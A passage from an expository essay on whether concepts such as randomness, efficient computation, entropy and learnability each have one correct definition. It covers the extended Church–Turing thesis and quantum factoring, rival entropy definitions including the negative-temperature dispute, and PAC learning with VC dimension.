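Some philosophers conclude that there are several legitimate concepts of randomness. Zaffora Blando (2015) defends this pluralism in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, after finding three rival theses inadequate. Results in calculus lend it some support. A sequence of bits can represent a real number between 0 and 1. The Martin-Löf random numbers are exactly those at which every computable function of bounded variation (roughly, one whose total rise and fall is finite) has a derivative. A similar theorem about a more restricted kind of function characterizes the Schnorr random numbers. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter suggested judging definitions by how well they match such "almost everywhere" theorems,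 instead of trying to match intuition.

But having several useful definitions does not by itself mean that there are several informal concepts. Carnap's two concepts of probability answer different questions, and people can often tell which one they mean. With randomness, ordinary usage seems not to specify how powerful the tests should be. Watching coin tosses could not settle this either, because each class in the table has probability one, so a fair coin tossed forever would almost surely produce a sequence that belongs to all of them.

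## Polynomial time and the challenge from quantum computers

The definitions of computability from the 1930s set no limit on time, so a function can count as computable even if finding one value would take longer than the age of the universe. In the 1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed that an algorithm is efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve.

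The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives a standard example in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026). Given n men, n women and a list of who is willing to date whom, the task is to pair everyone off. There are n! possible pairings to check, or about 2.7 × 10³² when n is 30. A textbook algorithm needs on the order of n³ steps, or 27,000 for the same n. Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for the harder version, in which people aren't divided into two groups, and in the same 1965 paper he argued for polynomial time as the general standard of efficiency.

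### Why the choice of machine hardly matters

A Turing machine with several tapes can be faster than one with a single tape, but the single-tape machine can simulate it with at most a quadratic slowdown. It stores the contents of the other machine's tapes side by side, marks the position of each reading head, and sweeps across everything to carry out one step. After T steps the original machine has used at most about T cells of each tape, so each sweep takes on the order of T moves and the whole simulation takes on the order of T². Some slowdown is unavoidable. A two-tape machine can check whether a string of n letters reads the same backwards in time proportional to n, but a single-tape machine needs time proportional to n².

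A random-access machine, the usual model of an ordinary computer, can jump straight to any memory address. A multi-tape machine can imitate it by keeping a list of addresses and their contents and searching the list at every step. This again takes on the order of T² steps, provided that operations on longer numbers take the random-access machine more time. Simulating the multi-tape machine on a single tape raises this to the order of T⁴, which is still polynomial.

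Cobham also described the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines. As Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains, he started with a few trivial functions, such as adding a 0 or 1 to the end of a binary number, and the "smash" function x#y = 2^(|x|·|y|), where |x| is the number of binary digits in x. He then allowed composition, and a recursion that works through a number's digits one at a time, as long as the result never outgrows a function already in the class. Agreement between this definition and the machine-based one is better evidence than agreement between two kinds of tape machine. But Cobham needed the smash function to let lengths grow polynomially, and a faster-growing function in its place would have produced a larger class. This objection applies less to a theorem that Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved in the 1980s. It shows that P consists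 of exactly the properties expressible in first-order logic plus a form of induction, with no limit on time or growth in the definition, though only for structures whose elements are ordered.

Invariance alone can't show that P captures efficiency. The problems solvable in exponential time are also the same on all these machines, and nobody considers exponential time efficient. The case for P rests more on experience with algorithms. When someone finds a polynomial-time algorithm for a natural problem, a practical one often follows.

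### Which machines count as reasonable

The *extended Church–Turing thesis* generalizes from this agreement to claim that a Turing machine can simulate any reasonable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some modern theses named after Church and Turing are at best very distantly related to the original. The extended thesis concerns running time, which Turing's analysis of the human calculator didn't address.

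The thesis depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Suppose a machine can multiply two numbers of any size in one step. If it starts from 2 and squares 40 times, it produces a number with more than a trillion binary digits. A Turing machine would need at least a trillion steps to write that number down. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 that a machine with one-step addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division can factor an n-bit number in a number of steps roughly proportional to n. Complexity theorists exclude such machines as unreasonable. If their only reason is that these machines break the equivalence, the thesis is circular.

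A better reason is physical. Storing a trillion digits takes up space, and no signal can cross that space faster than light, so multiplication must take longer as the numbers get longer. Once we count more time for each operation on longer numbers, the equivalence holds again.

Encodings raise the same difficulty. In Boker and Dershowitz's example, someone describes a network by listing its nodes in the order of the route that the program is supposed to find. A less obvious trick is to write the number to be factored as a row of strokes. Trying every divisor then takes polynomial time, but only because the input has become exponentially longer. The usual remedy is to accept an encoding only if a machine can convert an ordinary description into it, and back, in polynomial time. This excludes both tricks but presupposes that we already know which machines are acceptable and which descriptions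 are ordinary. One can avoid part of this circularity by counting the work of preparing the input, which someone has to do, as part of the computation.

The physical resources a machine would need are therefore an independent reason for most of the exclusions. But relying on this reason turns the extended thesis into a claim about physics, and the machines that had for decades given the same class of polynomial-time problems all followed classical physics.

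### How quantum computers broke the pattern

The thesis had already needed one change. In the 1970s Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen found a fast test for prime numbers that uses random choices. At the time, nobody had a provably fast test that didn't use them. Theorists therefore restated the thesis in terms of Turing machines that can make random choices. The class BPP contains the problems that these machines can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

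A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Describing n qubits generally requires 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. The computer changes the amplitudes by applying simple operations, called gates, to one or two qubits at a time. A measurement at the end yields one string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. A good algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. BQP is the quantum counterpart of BPP.

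In 1993 Bernstein and Vazirani gave the first evidence that quantum computers violate the extended thesis. Their problem involved a *black box*, a function that an algorithm can query but can't look inside, and a quantum computer needed far fewer queries than any classical one. The next year Daniel Simon found a problem for which the gap is exponential. His black box hides a string s of n bits and gives two different inputs the same output exactly when flipping the bits of one where s has a 1 produces the other. A classical algorithm has to find two such inputs, which takes around 2^(n/2) queries even if it can make random choices. Each run of Simon's quantum algorithm yields a random linear equation that s satisfies, and about n of these are enough to find s. For n = 100, that is about a hundred queries instead of about 10¹⁵.

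Peter Shor realized in 1994 that a similar method could find the period of a repeating sequence, and that the period could be used to find factors. For example, to factor 15, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then repeat. The period is 4, so 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. A quantum computer can find the period even when the number to be factored has thousands of bits.

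With ordinary multiplication, Shor's algorithm needs on the order of n³ gates for an n-bit number N. The best classical method in practice, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. Ignoring other constants and the cost of correcting quantum errors, the two formulas give:

| Bits in N | Quantum gates | Classical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 10²⁶ |
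| 2,048 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| 4,096 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁷ |

### What is proved and what is not

Shor proved that an ideal quantum computer can factor in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that a classical computer can't. Simon's lower bound doesn't carry over to factoring, because it covers only classical algorithms that query a box, while anyone trying to factor a number has the number itself and can use everything known about arithmetic. Even a proof of P ≠ NP (that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm) would not show that factoring is one of those problems.

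Quantum computers can compute only the functions that classical computers can. A classical machine can simulate a quantum computer by adding up the contributions to each amplitude one at a time, which may take exponential time but needs only a polynomial amount of memory. This gives the last inclusion in P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with that much memory. Proving that BQP is larger than BPP would therefore also separate P from PSPACE, which is one of the field's hardest problems.

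Shor's algorithm refutes the extended thesis only if factoring is hard for classical computers and people can build large, reliable quantum computers. If factoring turned out to be easy for classical computers, the thesis could still fail because of some other task, such as simulating molecules.

Independent definitions of quantum computing also agree. In the circuit model, gates act on qubits one after another. Adiabatic computers slowly change the forces on a physical system so that it ends up in a state encoding the answer. Measurement-based computers start with a large entangled state and measure its qubits one by one, choosing each measurement based on earlier results. Topological computers move exotic particles around one another. Physicists and computer scientists have proved that each of these models can simulate the others with polynomial overhead, so they all define the same class,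 BQP.

If BQP is larger than BPP, classical and quantum models are rival groups of the kind Porter described for randomness. Adding more classical models, however varied, would not have exposed their shared assumption about physics. The quantum models have a similar weakness, because they all assume that quantum mechanics, with its exponentially many amplitudes, holds for large computers.

### Hardware

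In 2019 Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor took 200 seconds to sample from the outputs of a random quantum circuit. Google estimated that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years, but researchers with better classical algorithms later did the same task in hours. In 2024 Google showed on its Willow chip that encoding one logical qubit in more physical qubits lowered its error rate, a requirement for large quantum computers.

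Quantum computers have done less well at factoring. Recht (2026) says in the skeptical essay *Cryptopocalypse* that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with one. Others count larger numbers as factored, but in some of those experiments the experimenters had used the known factors to simplify the circuits. John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo showed in 2013 that this shortcut lets one "factor" a 20,000-bit number by tossing coins. The answer is hidden in the setup, as it is with the list of nodes in Boker and Dershowitz's example.

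### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made about quantum speedups on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) measures speed in "looks" at a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions. After T looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T and with values between 0 and 1. The theorem says that if such a polynomial varies much at all, some single bit has a substantial *influence* on it, however many bits there are. PSI gives the example

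f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where the influence of a bit is the squared change from flipping it, averaged over all inputs. This is 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. An ordinary computer can read x₄, put its value into the formula, and repeat the process with the polynomial that remains. Once no bit has much influence, the theorem implies that the remaining polynomial is nearly constant, so its average is a good estimate for most strings. The number of bits read grows only as a fixed power of T.

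A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about typical random strings with exponentially fewer looks than a classical computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that this leaves much untouched. Shor's algorithm depends on a periodic pattern that random strings almost never have, and simulating physics generally doesn't use a black box. Exponential speedups on random inputs are even possible for some search problems, where the task is to find something instead of answering yes or no. The theorem limits where a quantum advantage can come from, but the challenge to the extended thesis remains.

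Black boxes also cannot prove that thesis false, because a gap between two classes can exist with a black box even if there is none without it. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Tal, 2026) constructs a black box with which quantum computers can solve a problem outside IP, the class of problems whose answers a powerful but untrusted prover can demonstrate to a classical checker. This is impossible without a black box, because IP equals PSPACE and so contains BQP.

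### New algorithms on both sides

Factoring is believed to be hard largely because decades of work have failed to produce a fast method, and such beliefs can be fragile. Many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, requires exponential time, until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Within a day, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) applied the same technique to factoring. For every k, Rousseau's algorithm takes at most C·2^(n/k) steps on n-bit numbers, where C depends on k. This grows more slowly than any fixed exponential but isn't polynomial.

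In November, Google's AI system Cogentic found a randomized factoring algorithm with a proven running time of the same form as the number field sieve's. The sieve's running time rests on unproved assumptions. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports that the constant in the new algorithm's exponent is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the sieve. For a 2,048-bit number, this gives a bound of more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ steps, while trying every possible divisor takes about 10³⁰⁸.

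Quantum algorithms have improved too. Anthropic found one for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had chosen problems of this kind to resist quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reports that, with one parameter, the rank, held fixed, the algorithm runs in time n^(O(log n)), which is only slightly more than polynomial and better than any known classical method. But the algorithm needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks against the encryption standards now in use, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

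Randomness makes no difference for memory. OpenAI proved in October that an ordinary machine can solve every problem a coin-tossing machine can when both are limited to a logarithmic amount of memory (L = RL = BPL). Most complexity theorists expect a similar result for time, P = BPP.

The corresponding equation for quantum computers, P = BQP, would be far more surprising. On December 4 the investor Martin Shkreli said that OpenAI had disclosed a proof of it to US officials, with an algorithm too slow to use for now. Shaw (2026) notes in *P=bqp* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly what it found, so this is only a rumor. A proof would show that factoring is in P and that Turing machines can simulate quantum computers with only a polynomial slowdown, as the extended thesis claims.

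## Entropy in heat, statistical mechanics and information

Entropy began as a formal definition, unlike effective calculability and randomness, which were informal concepts long before anyone defined them. Rudolf Clausius coined the word in 1865 for a quantity that physicists could calculate from measurements of heat and temperature. The associations with disorder and missing information came later. Physicists and engineers also gave the name to other quantities, several of which share the same formula, although the people who introduced them were trying to answer different questions.

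### What each definition was for

Clausius wanted to know which changes can happen by themselves. Energy doesn't settle this, since the total stays the same whether heat flows from a hot body to a cold one or the other way. He supposed that a body takes in heat slowly, along a path that one could reverse at any point, and divided each small amount of heat dQ by the absolute temperature T at which it enters:

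ΔS = ∫ dQ/T

A body's change in entropy depends only on its initial and final states. If 300 joules leave a large body at 400 kelvin and enter another at 300 kelvin, the first loses 0.75 joules per kelvin of entropy and the second gains 1, so the total rises by 0.25. By the *second law of thermodynamics*, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, so the heat can't flow back by itself.

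Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to explain this law mechanically. A *microstate* gives the position and velocity of every molecule, while a *macrostate* gives only large-scale properties such as pressure and density. If W microstates belong to a macrostate, its Boltzmann entropy is

S = k log W

where log is the natural logarithm and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Since positions and velocities vary continuously, W is strictly a volume in the space of microstates and not a count.

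J. Willard Gibbs wanted a general method for calculating thermodynamic properties. In 1902 he imagined a large collection of copies of a system, all in different microstates, and gave each microstate i a probability pᵢ. His entropy is

S = −k Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. John von Neumann's quantum version of 1927, −k tr(ρ log ρ), applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of a density matrix ρ, which does the job of the probabilities.

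Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, wanted to measure how much information a source of messages produces. *Entropy* (Frigg and Werndl, 2011) lists requirements that lead to his 1948 measure. It must vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely messages, add up over independent messages, and stay the same when a choice is split into stages. Only −Σ p log p meets all of these, apart from the choice of unit. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

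These definitions are not all independent. Boltzmann had used a similar formula for gases before Gibbs published his, and Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues presume in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) that Boltzmann's formula inspired Gibbs. Shannon started from messages, but he noticed that his formula resembled theirs. According to a story that Myron Tribus and Edward McIrvine published in 1971, von Neumann advised Shannon to use the name "entropy" because physicists already had the formula and because nobody knew what entropy really was.

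### A gas that doubles its volume

Suppose an ideal gas of N molecules, which exert no forces on each other at a distance, expands to twice its volume at constant temperature.

To apply Clausius's definition, we can let the gas push a piston slowly until its volume doubles at constant temperature T. Its pressure is NkT/V, so it does NkT ln 2 of work and takes in the same amount of heat. Dividing this heat by T gives an entropy increase of Nk ln 2. If the gas instead expands into a vacuum when a partition is removed, no heat flows, but the entropy rises by the same amount because the gas has the same initial and final states as in the slow expansion.

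Each molecule now has twice as many possible positions. In Boltzmann's definition, this multiplies W by 2ᴺ and so adds k ln 2ᴺ, or N k ln 2, to the entropy. In Gibbs's definition, the equilibrium distribution spreads over 2ᴺ times as many microstates, each with 1/2ᴺ of the former probability, which also adds N k ln 2. In Shannon's definition, the entropy rises by N bits, because locating the molecules as precisely as before takes one more yes-or-no question about each, such as "Is it in the left half?" One bit therefore corresponds to k ln 2. For a mole of gas, the increase is 5.76 joules per kelvin, or 6 × 10²³ bits.

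This example is unusually favorable to agreement. The molecules' positions are all equally likely, and for n equally likely possibilities −Σ p log p is just log n, so Gibbs's and Shannon's formulas reduce to Boltzmann's. Many other formulas do too. Alfréd Rényi dropped the requirement about splitting a choice into stages and obtained a whole family of measures,

(1/(1 − q)) log Σ pᵢ^q

with one for each positive q other than 1. Every one of them gives N bits for the gas. For the biased coin, however, the measure with q = 2 gives 0.29 bits where Shannon's gives 0.47.

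The absence of forces between molecules also matters. An earlier formula of Boltzmann's used the distribution of individual molecules over positions and velocities. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, showed that a formula of this kind gives the entropy the fluid would have if its molecules exerted no forces on each other, and that the error grows in proportion to the system's size. He did not extend this criticism to k log W, which he derived from Gibbs's entropy. Frigg and Werndl object that Jaynes's version matches Boltzmann's only when the particles don't interact, so his result does little to discredit Boltzmann. They also find it unclear whether the links they trace between Boltzmann's and Gibbs's entropies hold when particles interact. The ideal gas may therefore be a misleading example, as triangles were for the geometer who studied regularity.

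Entropy has one advantage over computability as a test case, because people can measure the quantity that the later definitions were supposed to match. In ice, where molecules interact strongly, the hydrogen atoms can freeze into many different arrangements. Linus Pauling counted these approximately in 1935 and predicted that an entropy of 3.37 joules per kelvin per mole would remain near absolute zero. Heat measurements by William Giauque and J. W. Stout the next year implied about 3.4.

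### An entropy that never rises

When the gas expands into the vacuum, Clausius's entropy rises but Gibbs's does not. Under the exact laws of motion, the probability distribution moves through the space of microstates like an incompressible fluid. It stretches into ever finer threads that reach throughout the larger space, but their total volume stays the same, so Gibbs's entropy, −k Σ p log p, never changes. Von Neumann's entropy is constant for the same reason, and for an isolated quantum system in a single definite state it is always zero, even while heat spreads through the system.

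Gibbs suggested dividing the space into small cells and averaging the probability within each. The threads then blur together and the entropy can rise. Jaynes objected that this increase comes only from the choice of cells and has no physical significance. He used the constancy of Gibbs's entropy to prove the second law instead:

1. The gas starts in equilibrium, where Gibbs's entropy equals the measured one.
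2. It expands without exchanging heat, and Gibbs's entropy doesn't change.
3. It settles down, and an experimenter measures its new energy.
4. Of all distributions with that energy, the new equilibrium distribution has the largest Gibbs entropy, so the new measured entropy is at least as large as the old one.

The proof is short and allows any forces between molecules, but it assumes that the gas settles into equilibrium and doesn't explain why. The gas must also start in complete equilibrium. Jaynes pointed to spin echoes, in which a set of atomic nuclei with no visible magnetization suddenly becomes magnetized because of something an experimenter did to it earlier.

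Boltzmann's approach does offer an explanation of the second law. Goldstein and colleagues divide the space of microstates into regions, called macrostates, whose microstates look alike on a large scale. The equilibrium region is typically so much larger than all the others together that a system almost always ends up there. With only 100 molecules, the chance of finding all of them back in the half of the box where they started is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The law therefore holds for most microstates and for a very long time, but not for every microstate forever. However, the same reasoning implies that entropy was probably higher in the past too, which is false. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also assume that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.

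### One system or a distribution

Boltzmann's entropy belongs to the state a system is actually in, while Gibbs's belongs to a probability distribution. Goldstein and colleagues show the difference with a sealed room containing a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. After ten minutes the room's entropy has either kept its low value S₁ or risen to a high value S₃. Someone who thinks each equally likely has a distribution whose Gibbs entropy is

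(S₁ + S₃)/2 + k log 2

which is close to halfway between the two and is wrong in either case. A coin toss that switches the heater on or off produces the same distribution, so the trouble isn't confined to probabilities that describe someone's beliefs.

Gibbs's formula gives exactly Boltzmann's entropy if it is applied to a uniform distribution over the microstates that look macroscopically the same as the actual one. But the two agree only because Boltzmann's definition determined which distribution to use.

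### Whether temperatures can be negative

*Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (Dunkel and Hilbert, 2013) began a sharper dispute over two ways to define the entropy of an isolated system with energy E. *Nature Physics* published the paper in 2014 as "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures". The *surface entropy*, usually credited to Boltzmann, is the logarithm of the number of microstates with energy at or very near E. The *volume entropy*, which Dunkel and Hilbert credit to Gibbs, is the logarithm of the number of microstates with energy E or less. It differs from −k Σ p log p, which is also named after Gibbs.

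Consider ten atoms, each of which is either in its lowest state or excited by one unit of energy:

| Excited atoms | Microstates with this energy | Microstates with this energy or less |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 56 |
| 5 | 252 | 638 |
| 8 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

Temperature is the energy added per unit of entropy gained. Once more than half the atoms are excited, adding energy lowers the surface entropy, so the temperature defined from it is negative. A system at a negative temperature is hotter than anything at a positive temperature, because moving energy from the first to the second raises the entropy of both. The volume entropy never falls as energy increases, so the temperature defined from it is always positive.

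For an ordinary gas, the choice between surface and volume entropy hardly matters. Doubling the volume at fixed energy adds N k ln 2 to both, and even with 100 molecules in three dimensions, the two temperatures differ by only 0.7%. Dunkel and Hilbert concentrated on smaller systems. For a single molecule moving along a line, the surface entropy gives a negative temperature. For a quantum particle in a box of length L, it gives a pressure of −2E/L, although the particle exerts an outward pressure of 2E/L. Dunkel and Hilbert proved that the volume entropy always gives the correct pressure, and they required this kind of consistency of any thermodynamic entropy.

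Critics of Dunkel and Hilbert proposed other requirements. Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, argued that two bodies in thermal equilibrium should have the same temperature. Bodies that exchange energy tend to settle at the division of energy with the most microstates overall, where their surface temperatures are equal but their volume temperatures can differ. Frenkel and Warren also proved that the surface entropy meets Dunkel and Hilbert's requirement in the limit of large systems.

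Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"*, considered a system in its single highest-energy state, as in the last row of the table, where the volume entropy is at its maximum. If a sudden disturbance spreads the system over many lower-energy states, the volume entropy falls, contrary to the second law. *Critique of the Gibbs volume entropy and its implication* (2015) adds a model of two-level systems in which the surface temperature correctly predicts which way heat flows.

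Dunkel and Hilbert defended their view against both groups, but most later work disagrees with it. *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* (2021), a review, supports the surface entropy. *Spatio-temporal equilibrium thermodynamics of guided optical waves at positive and negative temperatures* (2025) calls negative temperatures "broadly accepted" and lists experiments with nuclear spins, cold atoms, quantum fluids and light. In *Negative absolute temperature attractor in a dense photon gas* (2025), for example, as light in an optical fiber becomes denser, its temperature rises, passes through infinity and becomes negative. The highest-order pattern of light then carries the most power.

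These experiments alone can't settle the definition. Dunkel and Hilbert accept that most particles in such systems can occupy high-energy levels, but argue that the number experimenters fit to the data is not the absolute temperature. Clausius's relation, dS = dE/T, doesn't settle it either, because *Comparative Microscopic Study of Entropies and their Production* (2024) finds that the surface entropy, the volume entropy and a third definition all satisfy it, each with its own temperature. The argument from heat flow is stronger, since predicting the direction of heat flow is much of what people want from a temperature. Experience with large gases had given no reason to choose between the definitions, but in small systems, predicting heat flow and giving exact pressures can favor different ones.

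### Jaynes's case for a single concept

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed that statistical mechanics is a form of inference. Someone who knows only a few facts about a system should choose, from the probability distributions that fit those facts, the one with the largest Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, because any other would assume something without evidence. If the only known fact is the average energy, this rule gives each microstate a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), which is the distribution Gibbs used for a system at temperature T. The Shannon entropy of this distribution, converted into physical units, equals Clausius's thermodynamic entropy.

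Jaynes didn't think that the matching formulas proved his point. In a passage that *Information Physics* (2010) quotes, he wrote that the content of the two theories "does not lie in the equations; it lies in the ideas". He was right to want more, because there is a simpler explanation for the match. Combining independent systems multiplies the number of possibilities, and only a logarithm turns products into sums. Any additive measure of equally likely possibilities will therefore be a logarithm, whether the possibilities are telegrams or positions of molecules.

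On Jaynes's account, entropy also depends on which variables an experimenter chooses to describe a system. A crystal of Rochelle salt has one entropy when described by its temperature and pressure, and another when described by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. *The Many Faces of Entropy* (Grad, 1961) likewise assigns entropy to a chosen description of a system, not to the system itself. Goldstein and colleagues partly agree, since someone has to decide which microstates look alike, but argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows.

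They reject the idea that entropy measures what an observer doesn't know. Heat flowed from hot to cold in distant stars before there were any observers, so nobody's ignorance can explain it. Jaynes partly answered this by arguing that W also measures how much control an experimenter has over the microstate, and that no process can be reproducible if it has to fit many initial microstates into fewer final ones. This answer depends less on anyone's beliefs, but it still refers to an experimenter, and the stars had none. Jaynes still has defenders, including McGlynn (2025), who wants to bring his largely forgotten treatment to a new generation of teachers and students.

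Frigg and Werndl take a middle position. They grant that one can understand most entropies, though not Clausius's, as variants of an information-theoretic notion, but they hold that these variants have different meanings and serve different purposes. They use the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between formal analogy, where the same mathematics describes two things, and material analogy, where the two things also share intrinsic properties. In chaos theory, for example, the definitions of Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy and topological entropy match term by term, but only the first uses probabilities. *Information vs entropy vs probability* goes further and denies that information is fundamental to the entropy of statistical mechanics.

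The shared formula alone is therefore weak evidence that the definitions capture the same concept. Jaynes had stronger evidence, because the distributions his rule yields make predictions that agree with measured heats and pressures. Researchers have also built measures of optimization and of consciousness on Shannon's formula, but no instrument like a thermometer can check those measures in the same way.

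### The heat it takes to erase a bit

Rolf Landauer proposed a more physical connection in 1961. *Landauer's principle* states that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The gas example, run backwards with a single molecule, shows why. A molecule in the left half of a box stands for 0, and one in the right half stands for 1. The memory can be reset to 0 without checking it first by removing the partition and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. Halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead held by lasers, and the average heat approached this limit as they slowed the erasure.

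Charles Bennett used Landauer's principle to explain why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, can't violate the second law. The demon has to record what it sees, and erasing the record generates at least as much entropy as the sorting removed. John Earman and John Norton objected that this explanation either assumes that the demon obeys the second law, in which case it doesn't need information, or doesn't assume this, in which case it has no basis for claiming that erasure generates enough entropy.

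Landauer's principle applies to information only through the physical states that store it, so *Infomechanics of Independent and Identically Distributed Particles* (2022) overstates the result when it credits Landauer with showing "the equivalence between heat and logical information". A page of 3,000 random letters has a Shannon entropy of about 14,000 bits, and a page certain to contain only the letter *a* has none. At k ln 2 per bit, the difference is about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. The sheet of paper has an entropy of several joules per kelvin, whichever text is on it.

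## Learnability, where some definitions coincide and others do not

Definitions of learnability have no formula in common, unlike the entropies, which share one but are often used to answer different questions. Even so, exactly the same problems are learnable under many of these definitions, at least when every label is yes or no. The definitions fall into two main groups, one for learning from random examples and one for learning from examples that an adversary chooses.

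### Learning from random examples

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed what is now called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner has to find an unknown target in a known class of yes-or-no rules. It receives random points from an unknown distribution, each with the target's label, and returns a rule. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels another random point from that distribution. A class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some sample size keeps the error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the target and the distribution.

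A *threshold* on a line labels every point at or above some cutoff 1 and every point below it 0. The learner can put its cutoff at the lowest example labeled 1, so it errs only between the true cutoff and that example. Its error exceeds 5% only if every example misses a stretch just above the true cutoff that has a probability of at least 5%. The chance that 90 examples all miss it is at most 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%, so 90 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

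A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, introduced by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the left point of a pair 1 and the right point 0. An interval labels the points inside it 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because they can pick out any subset of two points but can't pick out the outer two of three points without also including the middle one. Finite unions of intervals shatter sets of every finite size, so their VC dimension is infinite.

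For yes-or-no labels and under mild conditions, a class of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Both properties are equivalent to *uniform convergence*, which means that in a large enough sample, the error rates of all the rules are probably close to their true values at the same time.

An infinite VC dimension prevents learning. Suppose a class shatters 2m points, all equally likely, and coin tosses determine the target's labels. A learner with m examples has no information about the labels of the points it hasn't seen, which make up at least half of the total. It mislabels half of those on average, so its expected error is at least 1/4. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible because it limits the number of labelings. A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (m + 1)ᵈ ways. For intervals and 100 points, this allows at most 10,201 labelings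 out of about 10³⁰. The chance that a bad rule fits the sample well shrinks exponentially as m grows, and there are too few distinct labelings for these chances to add up to much.

The sample size that Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, give is

m = O((d log(2/ε) + log(2/δ))/ε).

Steve Hanneke showed in 2016 that a carefully designed learner needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, which is the best possible. The VC dimension d therefore determines both whether a class can be learned and roughly how many examples that takes. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) calls this a quantitative characterization. In a qualitative one, it matters only whether the dimension is finite.

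The history makes this agreement stronger evidence. Vapnik and Chervonenkis connected their dimension to uniform convergence in 1971, thirteen years before Valiant's definition. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Anselm Blumer and his colleagues were the first to explain how the dimension and Valiant's definition are linked. Norbert Sauer, working in combinatorics, and Saharon Shelah, working in logic, both published the limit on the number of labelings in 1972.

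The "mild conditions" exclude classes so irregular that some of the relevant probabilities are undefined. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) proves that they can't simply be dropped. It constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and a learner that always returns a rule fitting the sample but fails Valiant's test. But a different learner might succeed. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) shows that PAC learnability and finite VC dimension coincide for every class if one adds a further axiom to set theory.

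### Learning as compression

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth started from a different observation in 1986. Suppose the target is an upright rectangle, and the learner returns the smallest one that contains every example labeled 1. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of these examples determine that rectangle, so someone who received only those four could redraw it and recover the labels of all the others, however many there were. A *sample compression scheme* of size k does the same for every sample that some rule in the class fits. It keeps at most k examples, or fewer examples plus some extra bits, and a fixed procedure turns them into a rule that labels the whole sample correctly.

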